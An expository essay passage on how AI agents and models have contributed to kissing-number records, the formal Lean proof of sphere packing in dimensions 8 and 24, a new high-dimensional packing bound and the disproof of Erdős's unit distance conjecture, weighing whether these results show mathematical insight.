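Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the result. The same method led fairly easily to an arrangement of 600 points. An agent compared the arrangements of 594 to 600 points and found that they all shared 496 points. This suggested an underlying structure, and a search for additional points without whole-number coordinates led to 604.

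The final arrangement has a short description. On the scale just mentioned, each point is at distance 2 from the origin. Among the 496 shared points, 16 have a single nonzero coordinate, 2 or −2, in one of the first eight places. The other 480 have four nonzero coordinates, each 1 or −1. Their nonzero coordinates occupy 30 sets of four places, with all 16 choices of sign for each set. Any two of these sets share at most two places, so points from different sets have an inner product of at most 2. Two points from the same set differ in at least one sign, so their inner product is also at most 2.

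The other 108 points use three perpendicular directions in the last three coordinates: (2, 1, 2), (2, −2, −1) and (1, 2, −2), each divided by 3 to give it length 1. Of the 108, 96 combine √2 times one of the directions, or its opposite, with a 1 or −1 in each of two earlier coordinates. The last 12 combine two of the directions.

The 96 points fit because the three directions are tilted. In the inner product of one of these points with an old point that has a nonzero coordinate in the last three places, the earlier places contribute at most 1. The last three contribute at most √2 × 2/3, or about 0.94, so the total stays just below 2. If the three directions had pointed along the coordinate axes, the total could have reached 1 + √2, or about 2.41. A reader can see from this why all 604 points fit, but not whether a 605th could be added.

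The Station, another environment for AI agents, has added to the theory behind this record without raising it. According to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), it typically has six agents, based on different models, that choose their own research directions, run experiments, and publish papers for one another to build on. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, credit the Station with exact 604-point arrangements and theorems about their structure. Stephen Chung, Wenyu Du and William Wesley, who reported those results, say that the agents' theorems explain how the constructions work. Here, AI agents did much of the explaining as well as the searching, whereas with the Bruhat intervals mathematicians had to recognise the hypercubes in AlphaEvolve's output.

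### Human records that nobody could explain

People have also set records without knowing why their arrangements work. For decades, the best arrangements in dimensions 17 to 23 were slices of the *Leech lattice*, a highly symmetric arrangement in 24 dimensions in which each sphere touches 196,560 others. In 2022 Anqi Li, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for less symmetric arrangements.

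In these slices, the most common kind of point has an even number of minus signs among its coordinates. Two such points that differ only in their signs must differ in at least two coordinates, which helps to keep them apart. The same is true if these points all have an odd number of minus signs, which Li tried instead. In dimension 16, the change removed no spheres and made no room for more. But when she stacked layers of the altered arrangement to make a 17-dimensional one, the result had gaps large enough for new spheres.

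Li and her professor, Henry Cohn, then added 384 spheres, which raised the record in dimension 17 to 5,730. Similar methods gave new records in dimensions 18 to 21 but failed in 22 and 23. Cohn told Quanta Magazine that he was "still unnerved" by the result, because it isn't clear why changing the signs creates so much room. He also suggested that the best arrangements might have no "humanly accessible description". If so, machines might find arrangements that people could check but never explain. The 604 points in dimension 11 became easier to describe as the agents improved them, so they are not an example of this.

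In dimension 12, a human record came first and an explanation followed. The best known arrangement had 840 points from 1971 until June 2026, when Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun (2026), in *Structure of kissing arrangements in ℝ¹²*, found one with 841. They had first discovered that some 840-point arrangements are flexible, meaning that certain points can move while most of the others stay fixed. They started from a flexible arrangement, added a point in a random direction, and used a standard numerical method to push all 841 points apart. The largest inner product was 0.49999994, just under the limit.

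The result was a file of numbers, which *A quaternionic construction behind 841-point kissing arrangement in ℝ¹²* (Takhanov, 2026) calls "easy to check but difficult to compress". Three months after the discovery, Takhanov found a way to describe the result. He divided the 12 coordinates into three groups of four and treated each group as a *quaternion*, a four-part number that extends the complex numbers. This let him write down a new 840-point arrangement using short algebraic rules.

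After a suitable rotation, 816 points of the 840-point arrangement typically lie about 0.08 from their counterparts in the 841-point arrangement. The other 24 are typically about 0.55 away from theirs. All 24 lie entirely in the third group of coordinates, where the remaining points take up less space, and the 841st point lies mostly there too. Takhanov warns that this spare space is not enough by itself, because the extra point fits only after the others have shifted slightly. His account shows where the room came from but does not prove from general principles that 841 points must fit.

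### PackingStar's matrix game

The files in dimensions 11 and 12 recorded points by their coordinates. PackingStar, the system described in *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2025), works directly with inner products. It builds a *Gram matrix*, a square table of the inner products of every pair of points. For the six points in the plane, the first row is 1, 1/2, −1/2, −1, −1/2, 1/2, and each later row shifts the previous one a place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. The table determines the arrangement, apart from rotations and reflections.

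But not every table describes real points. If two points are opposite each other, for example, a third cannot be 60 degrees from both. The system must fill in the table so that the entries are consistent and the points fit in the chosen number of dimensions.

PackingStar treats this as a cooperative game for two players. The Filler adds a point by filling in a new row and column, choosing the values from a short list such as −1, −1/4, 0 and 1/4. The Corrector examines the whole table and removes points that seem to prevent further growth. Both players receive the same reward, the final number of points, and improve by playing many games. The list is short because large arrangements have often been found to contain only a few different angles. Like Ganzhinov's symmetry requirement, this restriction makes the search manageable by ruling out most arrangements in advance.

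Ma and colleagues report new records in dimensions 25 to 31. Mathematicians had built arrangements in these dimensions by starting from the Leech lattice and choosing a block of its points whose inner products with one another are at most 1/4. In dimension 25, they could replace each point in the block with two copies, one on each side of the 24-dimensional space, so every point in the block added one to the total. PackingStar found blocks of 496 points, eight more than the previous best, which raised the record from 197,048 to 197,056.

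The developers found the larger blocks by having PackingStar produce many different 488-point blocks and comparing them. One was unusually symmetric and contained a piece of a known optimal arrangement. Restarting the search from parts of this block produced blocks of 496 points. These differ in detail, but all contain the same framework of smaller structures, 28 with 16 points each and one with 48.

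People have since used PackingStar's patterns in their own constructions. By analysing its data, they built an arrangement of 142,155 points in 78 dimensions with inner products of at most 1/4, and connected it to the Fischer group Fi₂₂, one of the exceptional building blocks in the theory of symmetry. Mathematicians also used PackingStar's blocks to place 867 points in 18 dimensions with inner products of at most 5/14, which beat the previous record for that limit. This reuse is good evidence that the output contains mathematics people can learn from. It is weaker evidence that PackingStar itself understands the mathematics, because its developers chose to work with Gram matrices and people drew the wider conclusions.

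### Making room in dimension 25

Yang and colleagues say that Qiushi Engine, their team of AI agents, can change how it represents a problem. In September 2026 they reported new lower bounds in 19 dimensions between 25 and 55. The gains range from a single point in dimensions 25 and 27 to 8,736 points in dimension 43. According to the paper, the system carried out the searches, the mathematical analysis and the checks. Each bound comes with a proof and data that a computer can verify. In dimension 38, for example, the 288 new points come from vectors of the Leech lattice that are longer than those mathematicians normally use for kissing arrangements.

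The single new point in dimension 25 shows how detailed these explanations are. The system started from a publicly available arrangement of 197,579 points. These can be pictured on a globe of radius 2 whose equator is the 24-dimensional sphere that holds the Leech arrangement. The inner product of any two distinct points is at most 2. The starting arrangement replaces 1,016 of the Leech points with a pair of points each, one at height 1 and one at height −1, and adds three further points.

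The aim is to add a point Q at height −1. Its position along the equator is √3 times a direction n, so Q has the required length of 2. Only 552 points on the equator are too close to Q. They form a layer because they all have the same coordinate along n, about 1.225. Each has an inner product with Q of √3 × 1.225, or about 2.12, slightly over the limit.

The construction moves the whole layer of 552 points, since removing them would lose 552 spheres to gain one. Each point's coordinate along n falls from about 1.225 to 1.220, its height rises from 0 to about 0.112, and its other coordinates stay the same. The exact values keep every point at distance 2 from the centre, preserve all the inner products within the layer, and reduce each point's inner product with Q to exactly 2 (√3 × 1.220 − 0.112 ≈ 2). All 552 spheres then touch the new one without overlapping it.

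The layer must also stay far enough from the other points on the equator, and the earlier removals make this possible. Each point w in the layer had a partner u in the Leech arrangement, with coordinate −1.225 along n and otherwise the same coordinates. The builders had already removed all 552 partners. When w moves, the 24-dimensional part of its new position is on the straight line between w and u. Any other point left on the equator has an inner product of at most 2 with both w and u, because all three belong to the Leech arrangement. It therefore has an inner product of at most 2 with every position between them. The height of the new position doesn't change the inner product, since points on the equator have height 0.

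One point below the equator is still too close to Q, and one above it is still too close to the moved layer. The construction replaces both with new points, and a program checks the remaining pairs with strict limits on rounding error. The total is now 197,580. Yang and colleagues also prove that this way of moving the layer to make room for Q always requires at least two such replacements.

### Does a new representation count as insight?

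Yang and colleagues argue that the main task in a hard search may be to find "the representation in which progress becomes possible". In dimension 25, the useful step was to treat 552 points as a single layer, so that one position on a circle, given by the layer's height and its coordinate along n, replaced 552 separate movements. This step also explains where the extra room came from, and the supporting lemma applies to any layer with the same geometry. A mathematician who found it would reasonably call it an idea, even though it gained only one point.

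However, the idea is a small step from earlier work. Rustem Takhanov and Stanislav Yun had already moved points in the blocks above and below the equator, while leaving the rest of the arrangement fixed. Qiushi Engine's construction moves points on the equator too. Human mathematicians often make progress through variations of this size, so this doesn't set the system apart from them. Its failed attempts might show whether it had a reason to consider the whole layer or tried many groupings until one worked.

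*Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) covers some of the same dimensions as Qiushi Engine's results, but its human author proposed the problem, the approach and the specific experiments. An AI agent then wrote and ran the code and prepared the manuscript. A reader could not tell from the theorems alone which of the two projects had a person choosing the direction.

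Finding a useful representation and understanding why it works can also be separate steps. Li's use of an odd number of minus signs led to new records that she and Cohn could not fully explain. Takhanov used quaternions to explain a record that already existed. The moving layer in dimension 25 both produced the extra point and showed why there was room for it. If insight means seeing why a construction works, this machine result better qualifies as insight than some of the human records do.

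## Sphere packing: proving that nothing better exists

The 604 points in dimension 11 prove a lower bound by themselves. An upper bound is a statement about every arrangement, so proving one takes an argument that applies to all of them, including those nobody has thought of. If AI systems in general could not produce such an argument, as AlphaEvolve cannot, their work would clearly differ in kind from that of mathematicians.

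The best place to test this is the older problem of packing equal spheres throughout space. The *density* of a packing is the share of space that the spheres fill. On a very large table, coins in a square grid cover about 78.5% of the surface and coins in a honeycomb pattern cover about 90.7%, according to Murtagh's *OpenAI cracks the hidden math that keeps your texts from turning to gibberish*. No arrangement of coins covers more than the honeycomb. *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture* (2026) credits Axel Thue with announcing this result and László Fejes Tóth with the first complete proof three decades later. In three dimensions, Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that the way greengrocers stack oranges, with a density of about 74%, was the best possible. Hales announced his proof in 1998.

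### One function for every packing

In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published a way to bound every packing in a given dimension by means of a single function. Choose the scale so that the spheres have diameter 1, which means that their centres are at least 1 apart. The theorem, as Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) state it in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, concerns a smooth function f that dies away quickly far from the origin and meets three conditions:

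- f is not zero everywhere.
- f(x) is zero or negative whenever x is at distance 1 or more from the origin.
- The Fourier transform of f, written f̂, is never negative.

No packing in that dimension can then have a density greater than f(0)/f̂(0) times the volume of one sphere.

The Fourier transform treats a function f as a mixture of waves, and f̂(y) measures how much of the wave with frequency y the mixture contains. The value f̂(0) is the total of f over all of space.

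The proof relies on a classical identity called the Poisson summation formula. It applies to a *lattice*, a grid of points that looks the same from each of its points, like the corners of the squares on an endless chessboard. Every lattice has a *dual lattice*, which consists of the frequencies whose waves take the same value at all the lattice points. If each cell of the lattice has volume V, the formula reads

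sum of f over the lattice = (1/V) × sum of f̂ over the dual lattice.

Suppose the centres of the spheres form a lattice. On the left, the origin contributes f(0). Every other lattice point is at distance 1 or more, so it contributes zero or less, and the whole sum is at most f(0). On the right, no term is negative, so the sum is at least the term for frequency zero, which is f̂(0)/V. Therefore f̂(0)/V ≤ f(0), or 1/V ≤ f(0)/f̂(0). Each cell contains one sphere, so 1/V is the number of spheres per unit of volume. Multiplying by the volume of a sphere gives the density, and the theorem follows.

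Most packings are not lattices, but a small change extends the argument to any repeating pattern. If each cell contains N centres, we apply the formula to the differences between centres, for all pairs, and add the results. Each centre paired with itself contributes f(0), and all other differences contribute zero or less, so the left side is at most N × f(0). On the right, each value of f̂ is multiplied by a squared quantity, which cannot be negative and equals N² at frequency zero. This gives N/V ≤ f(0)/f̂(0), the same bound as before. The bound then holds for every packing, because repeating patterns can come as close as desired to its density. To construct one, we cut an enormous cube out of the packing, discard the spheres that cross the boundary, and repeat the cube.

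In one dimension the "spheres" are segments of length 1 on a line. Let f(x) be 1 − |x| between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere, so that its graph is a triangle. Its Fourier transform is (sin πy / πy)², which is a square and so never negative. The height of the triangle is 1 and so is its area, so the bound on the density is 1/1 × 1 = 1. Segments laid end to end attain it. (The triangle has corners, but a slightly more general version of the theorem allows them.)

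This function gives the exact answer because every inequality in the argument holds with equality. The triangle and its Fourier transform are both zero at every nonzero integer. In any dimension, a function that proves a lattice optimal must likewise be zero at every nonzero lattice point, and its transform must be zero at every nonzero point of the dual lattice.

### Viazovska's function

Cohn and Elkies believed that such perfect functions existed in dimensions 8 and 24, where two exceptionally regular lattices were the obvious candidates for the best packing. Scientific American's *Multidimensional "Sphere Packing" Solutions Stack Up as a Major Mathematical Breakthrough* reports that nobody could find the functions for more than a dozen years.

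The candidate in dimension 8 is the E₈ lattice. Its points have eight coordinates, either all whole numbers or all whole numbers plus one half, and the coordinates add up to an even number. Neighbouring points are √2 apart, and the other distances between points are √4, √6, √8 and so on. The spheres fill π⁴/384 of the space, about 25.4%. The perfect function has to be zero at all of these distances, and because E₈ is its own dual, so does the function's Fourier transform. Beyond √2 the function may never be positive, so it has to touch zero at each later distance without crossing it. This is hard to arrange because changing the function near one distance alters its transform everywhere, so the two can't be adjusted separately.

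Maryna Viazovska, then a postdoctoral researcher in Berlin, solved the problem in March 2016. She built her function g from two pieces, a and b. The Fourier transform leaves a unchanged and reverses the sign of b, so the transform of g is the same mixture of a and b with the sign of b reversed. She could therefore control both g and its transform by designing the two pieces well.

At distances |x| greater than √2 from the origin, each piece is the product of sin²(π|x|²/2) and an integral. The sine is zero whenever |x|² is an even number, and because it is squared, the curve touches zero without crossing. These zeros are at exactly the distances that occur in E₈.

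The integrals must also give the pieces their symmetry. Each integral mixes bell curves of different widths, such as e^(−πt|x|²), where a larger t means a narrower bell. The Fourier transform exchanges narrow bells and wide ones. In dimension 8, it replaces t by 1/t and divides the result by t⁴. Number theorists have long studied *modular forms*, highly symmetric functions whose values at t and 1/t are related by a simple rule. Viazovska used modular forms, and close relatives called quasimodular forms, to decide how much of each bell curve to include. With her choice, exchanging t and 1/t leaves the first mixture unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. The last step is to check two inequalities between known functions, which show that g and its transform have the right signs.

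A reader who follows this learns why the zeros are where they are and why it helps that E₈ is its own dual, as well as the value of the bound, π⁴/384. Even so, Cohn told Scientific American that the definitions looked "kind of ad hoc" at first glance, until he saw the transformations that justified them. Hales, who had looked for the function himself, said that nobody had solid clues about how to find it. Strangeness on first reading is therefore not evidence that a proof lacks ideas, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

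Within days, Cohn and three colleagues had worked with Viazovska to adapt the method to dimension 24 and prove that the Leech lattice is optimal there, with a density of about 0.19%.

The method does not extend to every dimension. In dimension 4, mathematicians expect the best packing to be a lattice called D₄, which has 0.125 centres per unit of volume when the spheres have radius 1. *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture* cites a proof that no Cohn–Elkies function can give a bound below about 0.129. If D₄ is optimal, proving it would require a different method. According to *Stochastically evolving ellipsoids with symmetries* (2026), mathematicians knew the greatest density only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 8 and 24 as of June 2026.

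### Gauss finishes the formal proof

Nobody doubted Viazovska's proof, and the project to formalise it began as a way of learning it. According to the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate on exchange at EPFL in Switzerland, met Viazovska there after a lecture in November 2023. They started work in early 2024. Viazovska wrote the first version of the *blueprint*, a detailed plan that divides the proof into small steps, and a group of mostly students and other early-career researchers joined them.

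By January 2026 the project had about 20,000 lines of Lean. They included definitions of a packing, its density and the E₈ lattice, a precise statement of the theorem, and much of the theory of modular forms that Mathlib lacked. Much of the work involved making choices that a paper can leave open. For example, the integrals in Viazovska's function run along paths in the complex plane, and on paper it doesn't matter which path connects two given points. Mathlib's results justified changing the path only for rectangles, so the team chose paths with right angles. For the two inequalities at the end, they used a more algebraic proof by Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student at Berkeley, because it looked easier to formalise than the original.

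Hariharan also used three commercial language models to help him prove in Lean that repeating packings can stand in for all packings. The company Math, Inc. contacted the team in autumn 2025, and its system Gauss, which writes formal proofs, filled 30 gaps in the code before the contributions stopped. One of these gaps was a version of an integral that the team had struggled with for months.

On 30 January 2026 the company's chief executive, Jesse Han, told Hariharan that Gauss had finished dimension 8. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, the work took Gauss five days, and the human team had estimated that they would need another six months with existing tools. The largest missing part was the proof that the Fourier transform leaves *a* unchanged and changes the sign of *b*. The proof requires bending the paths of the integrals until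 they touch a line where the modular forms are undefined, and Gauss proved that this step is valid. The code grew to 80,000 lines, and a later pass reduced it to 60,000.

The team then checked that Gauss had not altered any definitions, that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and that the code contained no obvious tricks. Meanwhile, Gauss formalised the proof for dimension 24 in two weeks, although nobody had written a blueprint for that case. "We only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else," Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American, although the company says Gauss also searched the literature when necessary. Gauss cut the two proofs from a combined peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

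Viazovska and her colleagues had already found the proofs, so Gauss did not discover a new upper bound. In dimension 8, it also had two years of human definitions and planning to build on. But Gauss did have to work out the many small arguments that a paper omits, and in dimension 24 it did so without a human plan.

### Verifying a proof and canonising it

In *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, a lecture at the Tata Institute in August 2026, Hariharan (2026) distinguished verifying a proof from canonising it, using the sphere packing project as his example. Verification was complete once Lean had accepted the theorem. But the project had set out to produce a proof that people could read, maintain and reuse, and the code from Gauss did not yet meet that goal.

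Hariharan and colleagues report that Gauss wrote some proofs hundreds of lines long, which are hard to maintain, and separate proofs of facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. It also proved special cases of theorems that Mathlib already contained in general form, and it often repeated an argument that a person would usually turn into a lemma. It introduced many small definitions with few or no supporting results, which would make them hard for other people to use. There was so much code that the team was still investigating how closely it followed the intended proof.

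However, Gauss proved one general theorem about modular forms that the sphere packing result did not require. The blueprint had mentioned it as a natural by-product, and theorems of this sort belong in a library.

Canonising in this sense is close to what Tao calls canonicalisation, but applied to formal code. It mattered more to the project than verification did. Avigad, whom Hariharan and colleagues quote, wrote that the correctness of the result "was never in doubt" and that the participants wanted to understand it better and build libraries for later work. A finished proof from outside could get in the way of these aims. Hariharan told Scientific American that the team had planned to make part of the formalisation an undergraduate's thesis. In September 2026, an article from his university still had the headline *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains*.

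Machines can help canonise proofs as well as verify them. Gauss did much of the shortening itself, and the last item in the outline of Hariharan's lecture is "Towards Autocanonisation". Still, in this project, generating the proof was easier for Gauss than cleaning it up. Gauss can use a compiler to check at once whether a proof is valid, but it has no comparable test for whether a lemma has the right generality. More training on well-organised libraries might narrow that gap.

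### The barrier of 1978

Viazovska's theorem concerns one particular dimension. Other researchers study how quickly the greatest possible density shrinks as the number of dimensions, d, grows. This matters to engineers because they can treat a message as a point in a space of many dimensions and the noise on a line as a sphere around it. A limit on packing spheres is then also a limit on how many messages a receiver can reliably tell apart.

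A short argument gives a lower bound on the best packing density in d dimensions. If a packing has no room for another sphere, every point in space is less than one diameter from some centre, since otherwise a new sphere could be centred there. Doubling every sphere's radius would therefore cover all of space. This multiplies each sphere's volume by 2^d, so the original spheres fill at least 2^(−d) of the space. The argument proves that packings of at least this density exist without describing one, so in high dimensions even a lower bound can depend on a general argument rather than an example. According to *Sphere Packings in Higher Dimension (after Boaz Klartag)* (2026), nobody knows an explicit lattice packing with density above 2^(−d) when d is large.

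Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein proved in 1978 that the density of a sphere packing in d dimensions is at most about 2^(−0.5990d). The Cohn–Elkies method later gave the same rate. Nobody improved the figure 0.5990 for 48 years.

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had done so. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the result as an upper bound "down to the Cohn–Elkies threshold". In each dimension, there is a limit that no bound from a Cohn–Elkies function can beat. *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound* (August 2026) gives this limit as 2^(−0.6044d) for large d.

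The change from 0.5990 to 0.6044 makes the bound shrink slightly faster as the dimension grows. Each added dimension multiplies the old bound by about 0.660 and the new one by about 0.658. Over 1,000 dimensions, the difference in rates alone makes the new bound about 40 times smaller.

The Cohn–Elkies theorem turns a question about all packings into a question about how low a bound the best function can give. Viazovska answered that question in dimension 8 with an exact formula. Astra's result concerns the rate at which the answer changes as the dimension grows without limit. It brings the proven bound down to the lowest exponential rate the method allows, so any further improvement in that rate will need facts about packings that the three conditions on f leave out.

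Salvatore Torquato and Frank Stillinger have conjectured that disordered packings exist with a density of about 2^(−0.7786d), far above the proven lower bounds, and *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound* shows that the Cohn–Elkies method cannot rule them out. In October, Gargava, Gröbner and Simkin (2026) raised the general lower bound to a constant times d² log log d × 2^(−d) in *A cyclotomic gluing construction for lattice sphere packings*, but the factor d² log log d grows far too slowly to close the exponential gap between this bound and the conjectured density.

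### OpenAI's walkthrough

OpenAI says that its system generated the mathematical arguments, that staff turned them into manuscripts with the same model's help, and that the model then formalised them in Lean. The company estimates that finding the solutions used roughly $2,000 worth of tokens at the prices of its existing model Sol. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) takes that to be the cost per problem.

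For each result, OpenAI also released what it calls the model's "narration of its thinking process". According to Willison, a language model wrote this document afterwards, reconstructing how the proof came together from reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish. It is therefore not the original record of attempts, which most machine proofs also lack. Willison would have liked to see the prompts as well, and he points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent similar sums on without success.

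The walkthrough can therefore help a reader understand the proof, since it shows how someone might arrive at it. It is much weaker evidence of how Astra actually arrived at it. Without the traces, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model had a plan from early on or tried hundreds of approaches and kept the one that worked.

People's accounts of their discoveries have the same weakness, since they too are told after the event. Viazovska told Scientific American that she had almost given up hope when she found a function that at first looked unrelated and then matched the work of Cohn and Elkies perfectly. But no written record of her thinking exists to compare with her account, whereas OpenAI has the traces and could release them.

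### Machines and upper bounds

The new bound shows that AI systems can help prove limits on how dense a packing can be. Astra proved a statement about every packing in every sufficiently high dimension, which no search through arrangements could have established.

AI agents have also proved that certain upper-bound proofs cannot exist. *Epi* (2026) describes an agent that studied the Cohn–Elkies method in dimensions 9, 10, 11 and 13. In dimensions 10 and 11, it showed that the best bound from any Cohn–Elkies function is higher than an upper bound on the density that Cohn and colleagues had already proved by another method. So no function like Viazovska's can exist in those two dimensions. The general strategy came from earlier work, and the agent found bounds strong enough to make it succeed.

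In other work, such as Zubrilina's *Improved lattice-packing bounds in small dimensions* (2026), a person has the idea and the machine does the calculations. Zubrilina starts from the fact that a lattice cannot have too many short vectors, which lets her relax one of the Cohn–Elkies conditions. The function may be positive for a short distance beyond the point where it would normally have to be zero or negative, because few lattice points can lie there. GPT-6 Astra carried out the numerical exploration, and the method gives the tightest bounds yet for lattice packings in dimensions 11 to 16.

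Viazovska, like Astra, worked within the Cohn–Elkies method, and nobody thinks less of her proof for that. This weakens the objection that Astra only took a method invented by people as far as it would go. Viazovska's proof does have two advantages over Astra's. It determines the greatest density exactly, which the new bound does not do in any dimension, though neither did the 1978 bound it replaced. It also contained an idea that five mathematicians could apply to dimension 24 within days. Astra's proof could be correct without containing such an idea, and specialists will have to find out whether it does by trying to use the proof elsewhere.

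## The unit distance conjecture: a machine counterexample and its explanation

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances in the plane that Paul Erdős had made 80 years before. By the end of the month, mathematicians had applied the idea behind the proof to another famous problem.

### Erdős's question

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A 5 by 5 grid, for example, has 25 points and 40 such pairs.

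In the same grid, the distance √5 occurs more often than the distance 1. It is the length of a knight's move in chess, and 48 pairs of points are that far apart. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 turns these into unit distances. The gain can be greater in larger grids. In a 100 by 100 grid, 19,800 pairs are at distance 1, but 98,176 are at distance √1105, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways: 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24².

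Erdős showed that, if the distance is chosen well, n points can have at least n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances, where c is a positive constant. The term c/log log n shrinks very slowly towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, every sufficiently large set of n points has fewer than n^(1+ε) unit distances. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

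On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of n, a set of n points can have at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. The conjecture is about how the maximum number of unit distances grows with n, so the model needed an infinite family of point sets to refute it, rather than a single one.

### More choices from the same prime

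Each point (a, b) in Erdős's grid can be written as a complex number a + bi, called a *Gaussian integer* when a and b are whole numbers. Some primes split into two factors among the Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, so 65 = 4² + 7² = 8² + 1². Each further prime p of this kind doubles the number of choices, but it also multiplies the squared distance by p, so the grid needs about p times as many points to fit that distance. The small primes soon run out, so each doubling requires multiplying the number of points by a larger factor, which is why Erdős's exponent falls back towards 1.

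The new construction gets many choices from the same prime. It uses *number fields*, which extend the rational numbers by adding solutions of polynomial equations. One such field contains √2 and therefore numbers such as 1 + √2. Replacing √2 with −√2 throughout keeps every sum and product correct, so each number in this field has two values, which for 1 + √2 are about 2.41 and −0.41. In the fields the proof uses, each number has f complex values, not counting their complex conjugates, and f can be arbitrarily large. A suitable prime, such as 101, splits into f pairs of factors.

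Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shortened proof. Its main steps are:

1. Find many numbers in the field whose f values all have absolute value 1. These will be the unit steps.
2. Take the integers of the field, divided by a fixed whole number so that the unit steps are among them. Treat the f values of each as coordinates, which gives a lattice in a space of f complex dimensions.
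3. Keep the lattice points in a region where every coordinate is at most a fixed size. Adding a unit step to one of these points gives another lattice point, which may fall outside the region. The share that stays inside shrinks as f grows, but the number of unit steps grows fast enough to outweigh this loss.
4. Discard all but one coordinate of each point. The remaining coordinate is a point in the ordinary plane. No two points land in the same place, and every unit step now has length 1 in the plane.

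There are at most A^f points, and they have on average at least B^f neighbours at distance 1, where A and B are fixed and B is greater than 1. Since B^f is a fixed power of A^f, the average number of neighbours is at least the number of points raised to that power. This power is the δ in the theorem.

The unit steps come from the factors of 101. Dividing a number by its mirror image gives absolute value 1, as in (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5. The shortened proof takes k copies of 101 and divides them between the two factors in each pair. There are k + 1 ways to do this for each pair, and (k + 1)^f ways for all f pairs together. These factors are *ideals*, which multiply like numbers but need not correspond to actual numbers. The combinations fall into a limited number of classes, and the ratio of two combinations in the same class does correspond to a number. If there are many more combinations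 than classes, some class must contain many of them, and these yield the unit steps.

Finally, the construction needs a supply of suitable fields. As f grows, the *discriminant*, a measure of a field's complexity, must grow no faster than a fixed number to the power f. Otherwise there are too many classes and the lattice is too sparse. The prime 101 must also split completely in every field. Number theorists could already build infinite towers of such fields, using a theory that Golod and Shafarevich developed in the 1960s.

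The shortened proof gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) raised it to 1.014 by sharpening every step. In *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, Emmerich (2026) used a computer to improve Sawin's choice of parameters and reports that others have since passed 1.036.

### What the model did

OpenAI says the system was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no added machinery for searching through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Sawin credits Lijie Chen with running the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney with verifying the proof. Alon and colleagues say that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", so people did not supply the idea. They add that people then improved the exposition with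 the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

OpenAI also published an abridged version of the model's *chain of thought*, the text a reasoning model writes while it works. The number theorist Arul Shankar reports that the model spends most of it looking for a counterexample. It went through ideas from many areas quickly, but once it reached the crucial one it worked towards the proof "quite methodically". Earlier it had written that the best point sets might require algebraic numbers of enormous degree (the degree of a field roughly corresponds to f), and that this might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

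This is evidence that the model was not searching blindly, since it had a reason to look at high-degree fields before it had a proof. The evidence is incomplete because OpenAI abridged the text, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers suspects that each written step may have taken much more thought than the text shows. Melanie Matchett Wood adds that one success does not show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong.

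The first version of the proof was more complicated than necessary. It controlled the splitting of many different primes, but Sawin noticed that one was enough. It also used a less convenient kind of tower, for reasons that remain unclear. Experts could simplify the proof quickly, and Shankar called the result a very "human" proof, though an extremely ingenious one.

### Why people had missed it

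Most mathematicians believed Erdős's conjecture and tried to prove it. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample.

Those who did look for a counterexample met discouraging evidence. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise the grid is to fix one larger field and take more and more of its integers. Every choice of field gives a bound of the same form as Erdős's, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of fields. The useful step is to keep the size limit fixed while the field grows. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from varying fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He had thought of increasing the degree but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He thinks AI systems may have an advantage here because they can explore such approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed.

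A solver also had to know the right number theory. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, thinks it was unlikely that one good mathematician would have that knowledge, seriously doubt the conjecture, and find other number fields promising enough to spend significant time on them.

### Judgements of originality

Most of the ingredients were old. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes of ideals, and coding theorists had long built high-dimensional lattices from towers of fields. Wood criticises the model's paper for not citing closely related work. She also believes that the experts who studied the solution would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had gathered them a month earlier to look for one. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Shankar,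 however, concludes that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

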